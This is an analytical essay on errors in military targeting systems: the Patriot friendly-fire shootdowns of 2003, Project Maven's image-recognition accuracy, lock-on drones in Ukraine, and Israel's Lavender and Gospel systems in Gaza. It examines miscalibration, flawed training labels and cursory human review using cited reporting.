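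The Tornado was shot down mainly because of the broad criteria and the missing IFF reply, though a Patriot crew more willing to wait might still have saved it. The decisive faults in the F/A-18 shootdown were the false track and the automatic setting, which made the system fire when the order was only to prepare.

### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to seek permission when a ballistic missile is approaching, so the rule protected aircraft but put people on the ground at greater risk. Luckily, Patriot did not need to intercept any more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

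The RAF's commander recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of failure. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control over Patriot. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for battalion command centres and better software for classifying objects and matching tracks from different sensors.

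In 2006 the Army tested new software and a larger command team, partly because it accepted that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. Hawley reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Trainers later added scenarios like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the software's classifications, but by 2017 the Army had not lengthened training substantially. The Defense Science Board had expected Patriot to evolve into MEADS, a better connected system, by about 2015, but the Pentagon decided not to field it, according to DOT&E, its weapons-testing office.

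US forces have since made a similar mistake with a different weapon. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Both crew members of the downed jet survived.

### Judgement before the radar finds anything

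A crew with a minute or less to act can check a reading or hold fire, but it cannot work out how many friendly aircraft are worth risking to stop one missile, so someone has to decide that beforehand.

Suppose a missile hitting a crowded base would be nine times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. By the formula used earlier for strikes, firing is worthwhile if the chance that the track is a missile exceeds 10 per cent. If the missile threatened only the battery, and losing the battery were as bad as losing the aircraft, the threshold would be 50 per cent. A commander could therefore reasonably choose automatic fire against ballistic missiles aimed at a base while demanding more evidence before a crew fires in self-defence.

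The formula applies only if the crew must fire now or not at all. If another twenty seconds would bring new information and still leave time to intercept, it is usually better to wait. The commander can make it a rule that crews hold fire until the last safe moment unless further evidence confirms the threat. Such a rule might have saved the Tornado. It would be harder to follow in a mass attack, when operators may have dozens of tracks to handle, and Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is necessary in those conditions.

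Decisions about where to place Patriot batteries also matter. The RAF inquiry found that the Tornado might have taken a different route home if planners had considered the batteries' locations and the areas their missiles covered. If interference caused the ghosts, the radars' spacing and operating modes also affected the danger to White before he took off.

Judgements made in advance can be poor, and software can apply them in settings they no longer suit. A Raytheon engineer told Hawley that the company had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike and few friendly aircraft would have been in the way. Over Iraq there were thousands of friendly flights for every missile, but the automatic mode still gave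 crews little chance to intervene.

Commanders therefore have to revisit these choices when conditions change or warnings arrive. Before the invasion, an officer in the battalion Riggs joined was sending daily reports of false tracks up the chain of command. Riggs saw no resulting change in the firing rules. White's father says that nobody told the Navy's pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

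## Image recognition in Project Maven and in Ukrainian drones

Engineers wrote the Patriot's criteria for telling missiles from aircraft. In image recognition, a computer derives the criteria from pictures that people have labelled, so the choice of pictures largely determines what the software recognises. The best-known military example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017 to search drone video for objects. Most public information about Maven's accuracy comes from the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who published a book on the project in 2026, so many of the figures quoted in reviews and interviews trace back to her sources.

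### Training a classifier on labelled pictures

To train software to find tanks in drone video, people go through thousands of still images, draw a box around each tank and label it. A single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book.

A neural network then turns the pixels of each picture into a score, z, for each possible label, and a standard formula converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1. With only two labels, "tank" and "other", the formula is

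p(tank) = e^z(tank) / (e^z(tank) + e^z(other))

If the picture shows a tank, the training program calculates a penalty of −ln p(tank). The penalty is about 0.1 when p(tank) is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1. The program adjusts the network's internal settings slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Engineers then test the network on labelled pictures that they kept out of training.

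The network learns to recognise tanks from labelled pictures rather than from a definition. Training strengthens any pattern that separates pictures labelled "tank" from the rest, and in desert footage that might be a dark block with a sharp shadow on pale ground. A network that relies on this pattern can score well on the test pictures because they show the same desert.

Maven's team struggled to get good images and labels. Manson told The Wire China that the team could not use years of old drone video because it was incompatible with current systems. The first labellers were volunteers from the armed forces, whose work was inconsistent, and some got so frustrated that they scrawled expletives on the images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which now runs part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. When the team tried to build an algorithm to find submarines,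 it learned that the hard drives on the Navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

### Why accuracy falls in a new place

Distribution shift occurs when the pictures a system receives in use differ from the ones it was trained on. The success rate of Maven models dropped from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground.

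An average test score can hide this weakness. On a test set of 900 desert pictures and 100 jungle pictures, a model with those two success rates would get 660 right and score 66 per cent, but its success rate in the jungle would still be 30 per cent.

A new viewing angle can also reduce accuracy. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, as reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

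Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, explained that such failures occur when most of the training images come from one vantage point. A driverless-car company can send out a van to film more pedestrians, but an air force cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle. Developers therefore generate artificial pictures from real ones to fill in missing angles, though they still need some real pictures to check that the artificial ones resemble what a sensor would record.

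### Why confidence can be wrong

The Air Force program reported 90 per cent confidence in its answers, but only about a quarter of them were correct. If it had been well calibrated, about 90 per cent of those answers would have been correct.

The formula for p shows how this can happen. A score for "tank" that is 2.2 points higher than the score for "other" always gives 90 per cent confidence, whether the picture shows a tank or an oddly shaped cloud. The figure reflects how well the picture fits patterns from the training set, but doesn't separately measure whether that set was relevant. Training can also push confidence too high, because the penalty keeps shrinking as p approaches 1, even after the network has the right answer.

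Engineers can rescale an image-recognition model's confidence scores to match its measured accuracy on new labelled images. But a correction based on images of desert may not hold for images of snow.

A careful commander with reasonable values can still make the wrong decision if a program's confidence is poorly calibrated. If the commander required 80 per cent confidence for a strike, the program's stated 90 per cent would meet that threshold, even though the true figure is 25 per cent.

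Simpson's numbers were rounded and described one test of one experimental program. Air Force Times later wrote that the result came from "real conditions", but in the original account it came from switching sensors during a test. The result is good evidence that a program's confidence can differ widely from its accuracy, but not a reliable measure of how accurate military software is in 2026.

### Maven from Somalia to Ukraine

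Maven's early models came from commercial software that could recognise wedding cakes and bridal veils, as Manson explained in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). The first algorithms, sent to Somalia in 2017, labelled a cloud as a school bus. The software assessed each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off and distracted the analysts, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, and the special forces disconnected it.

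After a specialist in drone video helped tune Maven, it detected someone hiding in bushes during a live raid whom no human screener had seen. But more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). A search tool with that error rate can still be useful if people check each detection and if missing a person would be worse than checking a false detection.

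Supporters often cite a case in which US forces were about to launch a drone strike when a shepherd walked into view. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice him, and the forces called off the strike. The Maven team later ran the same video through the software, which detected him in less than a second. In another case, that difference could save a life, but one video cannot show how often the software would miss a shepherd.

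*Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), found that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia increased when Maven arrived, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. The increase does not prove that Maven caused the harm, because the number and type of strikes also affect it, but it weakens any claim that better detection had already made those strikes safer.

The war in Ukraine tested the algorithms on a much larger scale. In early 2022 they could not recognise objects in snow, and they could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The Americans gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks queuing on the road to Kyiv and asked their suppliers to retrain the models, sometimes overnight, after which scores began to rise again.

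By May 2022 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps was regularly passing "points of interest" to Ukraine, and on its busiest day it passed 267. But long after its deployment there, Maven produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would give analysts 1,000 false detections to reject, which would take more than five and a half hours at twenty seconds each.

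For years Maven's team could not say whether the algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. In early 2024, Manson reported in Bloomberg that soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in snow. A fair test would also need the soldiers' rate in snow, because people find snow-covered tanks harder to see too.

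The value of a 60 per cent detector depends on how people use it. Suppose there are 100 tanks, and the soldiers and the software make independent mistakes. If the soldiers look only at what Maven flags, they see 60 tanks and confirm about 50. If they search every image themselves and use Maven as a backup, the soldiers and Maven together find 93 or 94, but this saves no labour.

### Twenty people doing the work of 2,000

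The best evidence in Maven's favour comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System for targeting. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and attended one of the development exercises. Participants find possible targets, remove any that are not both valid and lawful, rank the rest, assign them to units and fire. The exercises begin with simulations and end with live rounds fired at practice targets.

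*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) says the first trial, in August 2020, "did not go especially well". By 2022, a cell of about 20 people could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

Recognition software was only part of the reason. Without Maven, soldiers collected images, requested permission and matched weapons to targets largely by hand, and could make a mistake at each step. Maven highlights images for analysts and passes a target electronically from them to the decision-makers, to the firing unit and back for damage assessment. This prevents errors in retyping coordinates, even if the image recognition is mediocre.

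The comparison concerns speed and staffing. Commanders judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, and Probasco does not report what share of the chosen targets were correct. The 2003 cell was also working against a real enemy, while the exercises used practice targets. The figure of 20 includes only the targeting cell, not the labellers or the engineers at the 21 or more companies that helped build the system. Maven lets a small team handle far more targets, but a fair estimate of the labour saving would be less than a hundredfold.

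Army leaders hope units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting targets both chosen and dismissed. If 20 people split that work, with one person handling each decision, they would have 72 seconds for each. That is enough time to see that a supposed tank is a rock, but probably not to find out whether a warehouse has changed hands. One officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with Maven's suggestions in quick succession.

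The Corps tests accuracy every 90 days, Brigadier General John Cogbill, then its deputy commander, said in AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. Staff watch analysts confirm or reject what the software has labelled a tank, then compare the results with a baseline from 2020. Cogbill said the results improved every time, but still gave Maven a "C" in 2024.

Soldiers in the exercises also switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling, and in one case they worked with the developers to improve performance in changing weather. This use of human judgement is helpful and doesn't require anyone to outperform the software on every picture. However, people notice a false label on a rock more easily than a tank the software never marked, so they may catch only some of the decline in accuracy.

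### What changed by 2026

The figures from 2021 and 2022 describe old models, so they do not show what Maven can do now. Its software has become faster and more widely used. *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025) records that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, reported 20,000 active users in May 2025, more than four times as many as in March 2024. The delay in producing detections had improved by 80 per cent in a year. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the number of targets the system could process rose from about 1,000 a day to 5,000 after language models were added. It also reports Manson's view that the ability to cross-check targets is eroding.

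Whitworth said that the best way to judge the year was by how quickly the models ran. Speed matters when a launcher may drive away in ten minutes, but a faster model can still be wrong. Accuracy is hard to achieve because the objects take up so little of the image. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that a face fills about 80 per cent of the camera's view at an airport passport gate, while an object of interest fills about 0.02 per cent of a satellite picture. In a picture of a million pixels, that is 200 pixels, or a patch about 14 pixels square.

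NGA has begun to accredit models against a common standard. It had approved two by May 2025, and in 2026 it invited companies to submit others to a 90-day validation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. It also keeps many models tailored to different situations. This is a sensible response to distribution shift if someone picks the right model and notices when conditions change.

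From 2023 Maven's team collected a huge set of images in an effort to recognise Chinese ships, and in 2025 it showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, software that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson said in 2026 that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". On a drone boat with a single camera, a splash of seawater on the lens could make the software lose the ship.

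Recognition has therefore improved a great deal since the cloud and the school bus, but the size of the improvement is not public. Neither the Pentagon nor NGA has released an accuracy figure for the 2026 models to compare with the 60 per cent and 84 per cent of 2024. Publishing accuracy separately for snow, jungle, city and sea would be far more informative than publishing a count of users, and would reveal little about any single operation.

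### Drones that finish the flight alone

Most small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera, and a pilot steers them by watching the video. Jamming can cut the radio link, often in the last few hundred metres. One remedy is to run a fibre-optic cable from the pilot to the drone, which keeps the pilot in control until impact. Another is to let software fly the last stretch.

In a typical lock-on system, the pilot finds a vehicle, decides that it is a lawful target worth using a drone on, and marks it on the screen. The software stores the pattern of pixels inside the mark. In each new video frame, it searches near the target's last position for the closest match, then steers the drone to keep that match in the centre of the view, even if the link to the pilot fails.

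Following a marked target from frame to frame is much easier than Maven's task. The software only has to find the patch of the new frame that resembles the marked patch of the last one. It doesn't have to recognise a tank, so a model of tank missing from the training images causes less trouble. The software may still lock onto the wrong object if smoke hides the vehicle or a similar one passes close by.

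The pilot also cannot respond to anything that changes after the link fails. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres a second loses contact 500 metres from a target vehicle. It will fly for another 25 seconds, in which time a person could walk about 35 metres and reach the vehicle. A pilot controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable could still turn it away.

As long as a person marks the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon system. It would become one if the software could find another target after losing the original.

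Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times in March 2026 said it left the final strike decision to a person, according to the article as published in Air Force Times. One developer, Matviyuk, said that "the direct impact is always carried out by the operator's command" to protect civilians. The companies have an interest in saying so, and the policy doesn't show how often the software is wrong. But their caution suggests that the people who build these systems don't yet trust recognition software to tell a civilian from a soldier.

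The American company Shield AI says that munitions using its software hit their targets at least 75 per cent of the time in real conflicts, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. A hit rate like this measures whether the weapon reached the object it was aimed at, so a direct hit on a farmer's tractor would count as a success if the pilot had marked the tractor as the target.

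The United States wants drones that also choose their targets, because it expects jamming in any war over Taiwan and cannot control drones by cable across the sea. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that target recognition had not yet succeeded on these drones. Officials told her they would accept more errors at sea, where a missed shot hits water, than in a city. Their judgement that mediocre recognition is good enough at sea depends on civilian ships having left the area.

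Drone video from combat also supplies images for the next round of training. It shows the vehicles, nets and weather of the current front, and labellers can turn it into new examples within days, much as the Americans did with the column outside Kyiv. But pilots mostly film what they intend to attack, so a training set made from their videos will contain many tanks and few tractors unless someone adds footage of civilian traffic. An attack drone's video also ends at impact, so labellers need a second drone or a later image to learn what it hit.

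### Decoys and camouflage

An enemy can control some of what a sensor records. Decoys look like weapons, and camouflage hides or breaks up the patterns that recognition software relies on.

In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite images of an Army base, and the system sent its location to a Marine missile unit, according to C4ISRNET. The inflatable was the practice target, so the detection was correct, but an enemy's inflatable decoy would have matched the same pattern.

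Better shape recognition does not help software tell real launchers from convincing decoys. Suppose an enemy has 20 real launchers and 80 such decoys. Software that finds 90 per cent of everything that looks like a launcher will flag 18 real ones and 72 decoys, so a fifth of its flags will be right. Improving it to find everything will raise those numbers to 20 and 80, leaving the share at a fifth.

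Other evidence, such as engine heat, radio signals or fresh wheel tracks, can separate decoys from real targets. Whitworth likewise wants several overlapping sources behind each identification. The enemy can fake some of this evidence too, but each extra sign it has to fake makes a decoy more expensive.

Striking a decoy in an empty field wastes a missile. Civilians face more danger when soldiers hide weapons in ordinary lorries, because software retrained to detect those lorries will also flag civilian ones.

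Deception can also spoil the data for retraining. If a crew hits a decoy and records it as a tank, its image will be labelled as a tank in the next model's training data. Vehicles that the enemy hid successfully will be missing from that data. Checking the wreckage for metal or torn fabric would catch mislabelled decoys, but finding the hidden vehicles requires a different sensor or someone on the ground.

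## Lavender and other target-scoring systems in Gaza

Recognition software can search for a tank by its shape, but it can't search for a member of an armed group that way. Israel's Lavender system instead infers membership from records of how people behave. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, reports that the system gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant.

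Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets. All six spoke anonymously and had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israeli military says that Lavender is only a database and that analysts must verify every target themselves.

### Scoring people by resemblance

Software cannot observe membership of an armed group directly, so it relies on proxies, which are measurable signals that stand in for membership. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, then head of Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, suggested several: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. These signals may fit a fighter, but they may also fit a builder who has a militant cousin, buys cheap second-hand phones and moves wherever there is work. Human Rights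 Watch (2024) cautions that nobody without access to Lavender can know exactly which signals it uses.

The software also needs labels, the answers that people attach to its training examples. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that rates people by how closely they resemble militants already on Israel's lists. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was Lavender or shared its technology, and calls the method positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers start with a list of people whom intelligence officers consider militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, since nobody has a list of confirmed civilians. The program finds signals that are more common among people on the list than among everyone else, then scores the whole population by them. According to the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026),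 the data behind Lavender include phone locations, payments, video footage and family ties.

In its simplest form, the method depends on this relationship:

P(on the list, given the signals) = c × P(militant, given the signals)

Here c is the share of all militants who are already on the list. If 5 per cent of the people with a certain pattern of calls are on the list and c is 10 per cent, the program divides 5 per cent by 10 per cent and estimates that half of the people with that pattern are militants.

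The calculation works only if the known militants are a random sample of all militants. If intelligence officers found many of them by watching that same pattern of calls, the list might already include 25 per cent of the militants who show it. The true figure would then be 20 per cent instead of 50, and no one could detect the error from the program's own data. Lavender probably had this kind of problem. A senior officer, "B.", told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, yet most of the people Lavender marked were supposedly junior.

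A building is in some ways easier to list as a target than a person because it stays in one place, and a recent photograph might have corrected the entry for the school in Minab. People move about, lend out their phones and can leave an armed group without any outward sign. A scoring system therefore has to link a phone to a person, and then that person's behaviour to membership of an armed group. If each link is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, both are right only about 90 per cent of the time.

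### Who counted as a "Hamas operative"

Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, who do rescue work.

In a hypothetical example, 1 per cent of Gaza's population phones an ambulance dispatcher every day, and so do 1 per cent of fighters. If a training list contains 1,000 fighters, daily calls don't help the program identify fighters, because they are equally common on and off the list. If 200 of those fighters are replaced with civil defence workers, 90 per cent of whom phone the dispatcher daily, the list has 188 daily callers, of whom 180 are civil defence workers and eight are fighters. Daily calls are then almost 19 times as common on the list as in the population, so the program counts them as strong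 evidence of being an operative and gives a higher score to an ambulance driver who has never held a weapon.

Testing the program against the same labels would not reveal the fault, because the testers would count a civil defence worker as a correct result.

Human Rights Watch raises a related concern about Israeli military law, which has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. If the people who labelled Lavender's training data used similarly broad definitions, its scores would reflect those definitions, but Human Rights Watch does not know whether they did.

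Even a careful labeller would find some people hard to classify. One of Abraham's sources asked whether someone who helps Hamas without receiving a salary counts as an operative, and whether someone who left the group years ago does. More phone data would not answer these questions, because they depend on how "operative" is defined.

### The 37,000 people and the 10 per cent error rate

In earlier wars, officers cross-checked by hand the evidence that each human target was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, found his home and worked out when he would be there. They could do this for a few dozen commanders. After 7 October, Abraham's sources said, the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a human target, whatever his rank, which made the list too long for the old method.

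About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found that it had correctly identified the Hamas affiliation of 90 per cent of them. The army then authorised officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had chosen a name. Four sources said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people, a number that one source, B., described as the peak.

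If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were errors, it wrongly marked 3,700 people. Sampling error alone makes that figure somewhat uncertain. If staff checked 300 people, the true error rate would probably be between about 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

The 90 per cent accuracy figure depends on what the checkers counted as a correct result. A person could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing, because Hamas also ran Gaza's ministries and police. Abraham's article describes the figure in some places as accuracy in identifying affiliation and in others as accuracy in identifying members of the military wing. If the checkers accepted any affiliation, some of the people they counted as correctly identified were civilians, and the true number of errors was higher.

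Hamas's estimated size is another reason to suspect a loose definition. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an earlier investigation from November 2023, gives an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, or about 3,300 more. Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group that Lavender also covered, could account for the difference, but only if the system had found nearly every member of both groups, which would be remarkable because Israel had not been tracking the junior ones. Both numbers are rough, so the comparison does not prove that the definition was loose.

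The error rate also depends on the threshold, the score above which a person becomes a potential target. B. said that officers were under constant pressure to bring more targets, and that they attacked at a lower threshold on days when targets ran short. A broader setting brought in police officers and civil defence staff. Suppose that 20,000 people score above a strict threshold and 90 per cent of them are militants. If officers lower the threshold to add another 17,000 people, of whom only 60 per cent are militants, the list of 37,000 contains 8,800 errors, rather than the 3,700 expected from a 10 per cent error rate. A sample from the strict list would still show 90 per cent accuracy. Abraham does not report which threshold the actual sample used.

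The figure of 3,700 is not a count of wrongful deaths. The army did not strike everyone Lavender marked, and some strikes missed the marked person but killed others in the house. A strike that killed a wrongly marked man and nine relatives at home would account for ten civilian deaths. Civilians also died in strikes on men whom Lavender had marked correctly.

Nobody outside the army can replace the estimate with a count of Lavender's errors, and the army may not be able to either. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after a strike on a human target whether the strike had killed him and how many civilians had died. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped this step for junior targets to save time. The army thereby lost its best opportunity to learn how often Lavender was wrong. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI,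 likewise found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

The sources also disagree on how long the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted, which affects how many of the 37,000 it could have reached. One officer, "E.", said it lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said that automatic approval came about two weeks into the war and that, a few weeks later, the tracking lists expanded to everyone Lavender had marked.

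### What a 20-second check could detect

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target and checked only that the person was a man, which he could tell from the voice. The army assumed the military wings had no women, so a woman's voice meant the system had probably made a mistake. After this check, permission to bomb depended on the estimate of civilian harm.

This check could detect that a fighter had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son, his brother or a stranger. B. said that phones passed to other males made up most of Lavender's mistakes. A man's voice also could not distinguish a fighter from a namesake, a male relative, a policeman or a rescue worker. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human" apart from being a stamp of approval.

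An officer who spent more time on the same file might have found a conversation about a rescue job. But to find out who was carrying the phone that week, the officer would usually have needed new information, such as a recent call in which the speaker gave his name.

Checking 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, it would take about 230 analysts a month. The army's target division had hundreds of staff in 2023, according to Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff quoted by +972 Magazine, but they had other work, and an hour would not always have been enough. The army could have marked fewer people and checked each one properly without stopping strikes altogether.

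Some officers defended the short check. One said that in war only senior commanders were worth the time, and that for junior militants he was willing to accept the machine's margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", because everyone in the room had lost people on 7 October and the machine did its work coldly.

B. is right that grief and anger can distort how an officer reads a file. But by his own account, officers lowered the threshold when superiors shouted for more targets, so that pressure affected thousands of people at once instead of one file at a time.

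### Gospel, Where's Daddy? and family homes

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-based target system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. By 10 November 2023 the military had struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, an average of about 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014 it struck an average of at most 122 a day.

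One soldier from the target division told +972 Magazine that his unit was judged by how many targets it generated and had no time to examine them in depth. A pace of 430 targets a day would have put heavy pressure on any review system.

Gospel's output included the homes of suspected operatives. The case for striking a home depends on who lives there, which a photograph of the building cannot confirm. If the evidence against a resident is wrong, the house is on the list by mistake, even if the address and coordinates are exact.

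The Israeli army's targets in Gaza also included what it called "power targets", such as high-rise blocks and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that these strikes were meant to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas, and that officers could find some link to Hamas in almost any tower. The military said that all of the strikes had a legitimate military target. If the sources are right, the data about a Hamas office on the tenth floor could be accurate, and the main question would still be whether that office justified destroying the tower.

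Where's Daddy? tracks marked people and alerts officers when they enter a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it works. Abraham's sources said that officers preferred to strike people at home because they were easier to find there. One relatively junior officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

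Location data can be wrong within hours. One source described a case in which officers understood that a target was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a house when the target was out. Checking again just before the bomb fell might have caught this kind of error. But Human Rights Watch says phone location is not accurate enough on its own to show that a particular person is in a particular house, partly because people in a war zone often change phones.

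### Counting civilians by phone

Before a strike, officers also needed an estimate of how many civilians were in the house. According to Abraham's sources, software calculated this by reducing the number of pre-war residents by the share of the neighbourhood's population that had apparently left. If half had left, the estimate for a house with ten pre-war residents was five.

An average like this can be accurate for a street as a whole but wrong for every house in it. Suppose ten houses had ten civilian residents each, and five of the ten families left. The software would estimate five civilians in each house. B. said the limit for a junior target was at one stage five civilians, so all ten houses would have passed, although half of them still held ten people each. The occupied houses would hold even more people if relatives from other districts had moved in. One source recalled bombing a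 house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

The military estimated who had left northern Gaza largely from mobile phones, tracking the evacuation on a map of 620 blocks by the phone masts each handset could connect to. Human Rights Watch points out that Israel had cut the electricity, Gaza's only power station had stopped working, and bombing had damaged the phone network, so many people who stayed would have had dead phones.

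Suppose that a district had 1,000 phones before the evacuation and that the owners of 400 stayed. If half of those owners could not charge their phones, the system would detect 200 phones and estimate that 80 per cent of people had left, when 60 per cent had. It would then count two people in a house that held four. Missing phone signals made a district look emptier than it was, much as a missing transponder signal made the British Tornado look hostile to the Patriot crew in 2003.

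In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appears to be data from this system in the source code of the military's public evacuation website. The population figures matched ten-year-old census data. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used them. If the military used these figures to start its estimates of civilian harm, its count for each block was badly out of date before any adjustment using phone data.

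### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this. In an April 2024 reply to the Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts from +972, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Israel has also likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). A spreadsheet that ranked people by score could still do what the officers describe, so the comparison does little to contradict their accounts.

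The fullest official account is a statement that the IDF (2024) published in June of that year and last updated on 19 October 2026. It describes the following procedure:

1. Gospel suggests objects that may have a military affiliation, while Lavender organises existing intelligence about people.
2. An analyst independently examines the evidence and decides whether the object or person meets the legal definition of a target.
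3. An authorised intelligence officer approves the analyst's conclusion.
4. An operational commander decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm.

The statement says that nobody may identify a target solely because a person appears in Lavender, and it calls claims that the tools select targets autonomously "completely false". Human Rights Watch agrees that the tools are not autonomous weapons, since a person decides on each attack. Abraham's sources also described people approving every strike, but said these people had stopped examining the evidence behind it.

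The military's statement and the officers' accounts could both be right about some things, because the statement sets out what the procedures require and the officers described what happened in particular weeks. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who take the military's side and argue that the tools are only "a very preliminary" part of the process. But the two accounts contradict each other on the second step for junior targets. If the army told officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence, as the sources said, it suspended that step.

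The military's 2024 denial that it tries to predict who is a militant is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the Unit 8200 officer said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He said the tool had helped identify commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021, and stressed that people made the final decisions.

### What evidence since 2024 has settled

The evidence is much stronger for some claims than for others.

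| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| A tool rated people by their likeness to known militants | Recorded lecture and slides from 2023 |
| Gospel speeds up target production | Israeli military statement, November 2023 |
| A tool alerts officers when a marked person enters a place | Anonymous officers; Human Rights Watch confirmed the function |
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers |
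| A sample found Lavender 90 per cent accurate | Anonymous officers |
| The limit was 15 or 20 civilians for each junior target | Two anonymous officers |
| A check took about 20 seconds | One anonymous senior officer |
| Training data included civil defence workers | One anonymous source |

Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's 2024 report does not separately confirm the anonymous claims.

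More testimony came in September 2026 with *‘NAZA’*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor whose title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. It features 24 Israeli intelligence officers, according to the website NAZA Documentary. That many witnesses are less likely to share one mistake or grudge than the six in Abraham's earlier article. But the film is not fully independent of the article, because Abraham worked on both and the six may be among the 24. The military's statement, updated about five weeks after the film won a prize at Venice, still denies that Lavender or Gospel can determine a target.

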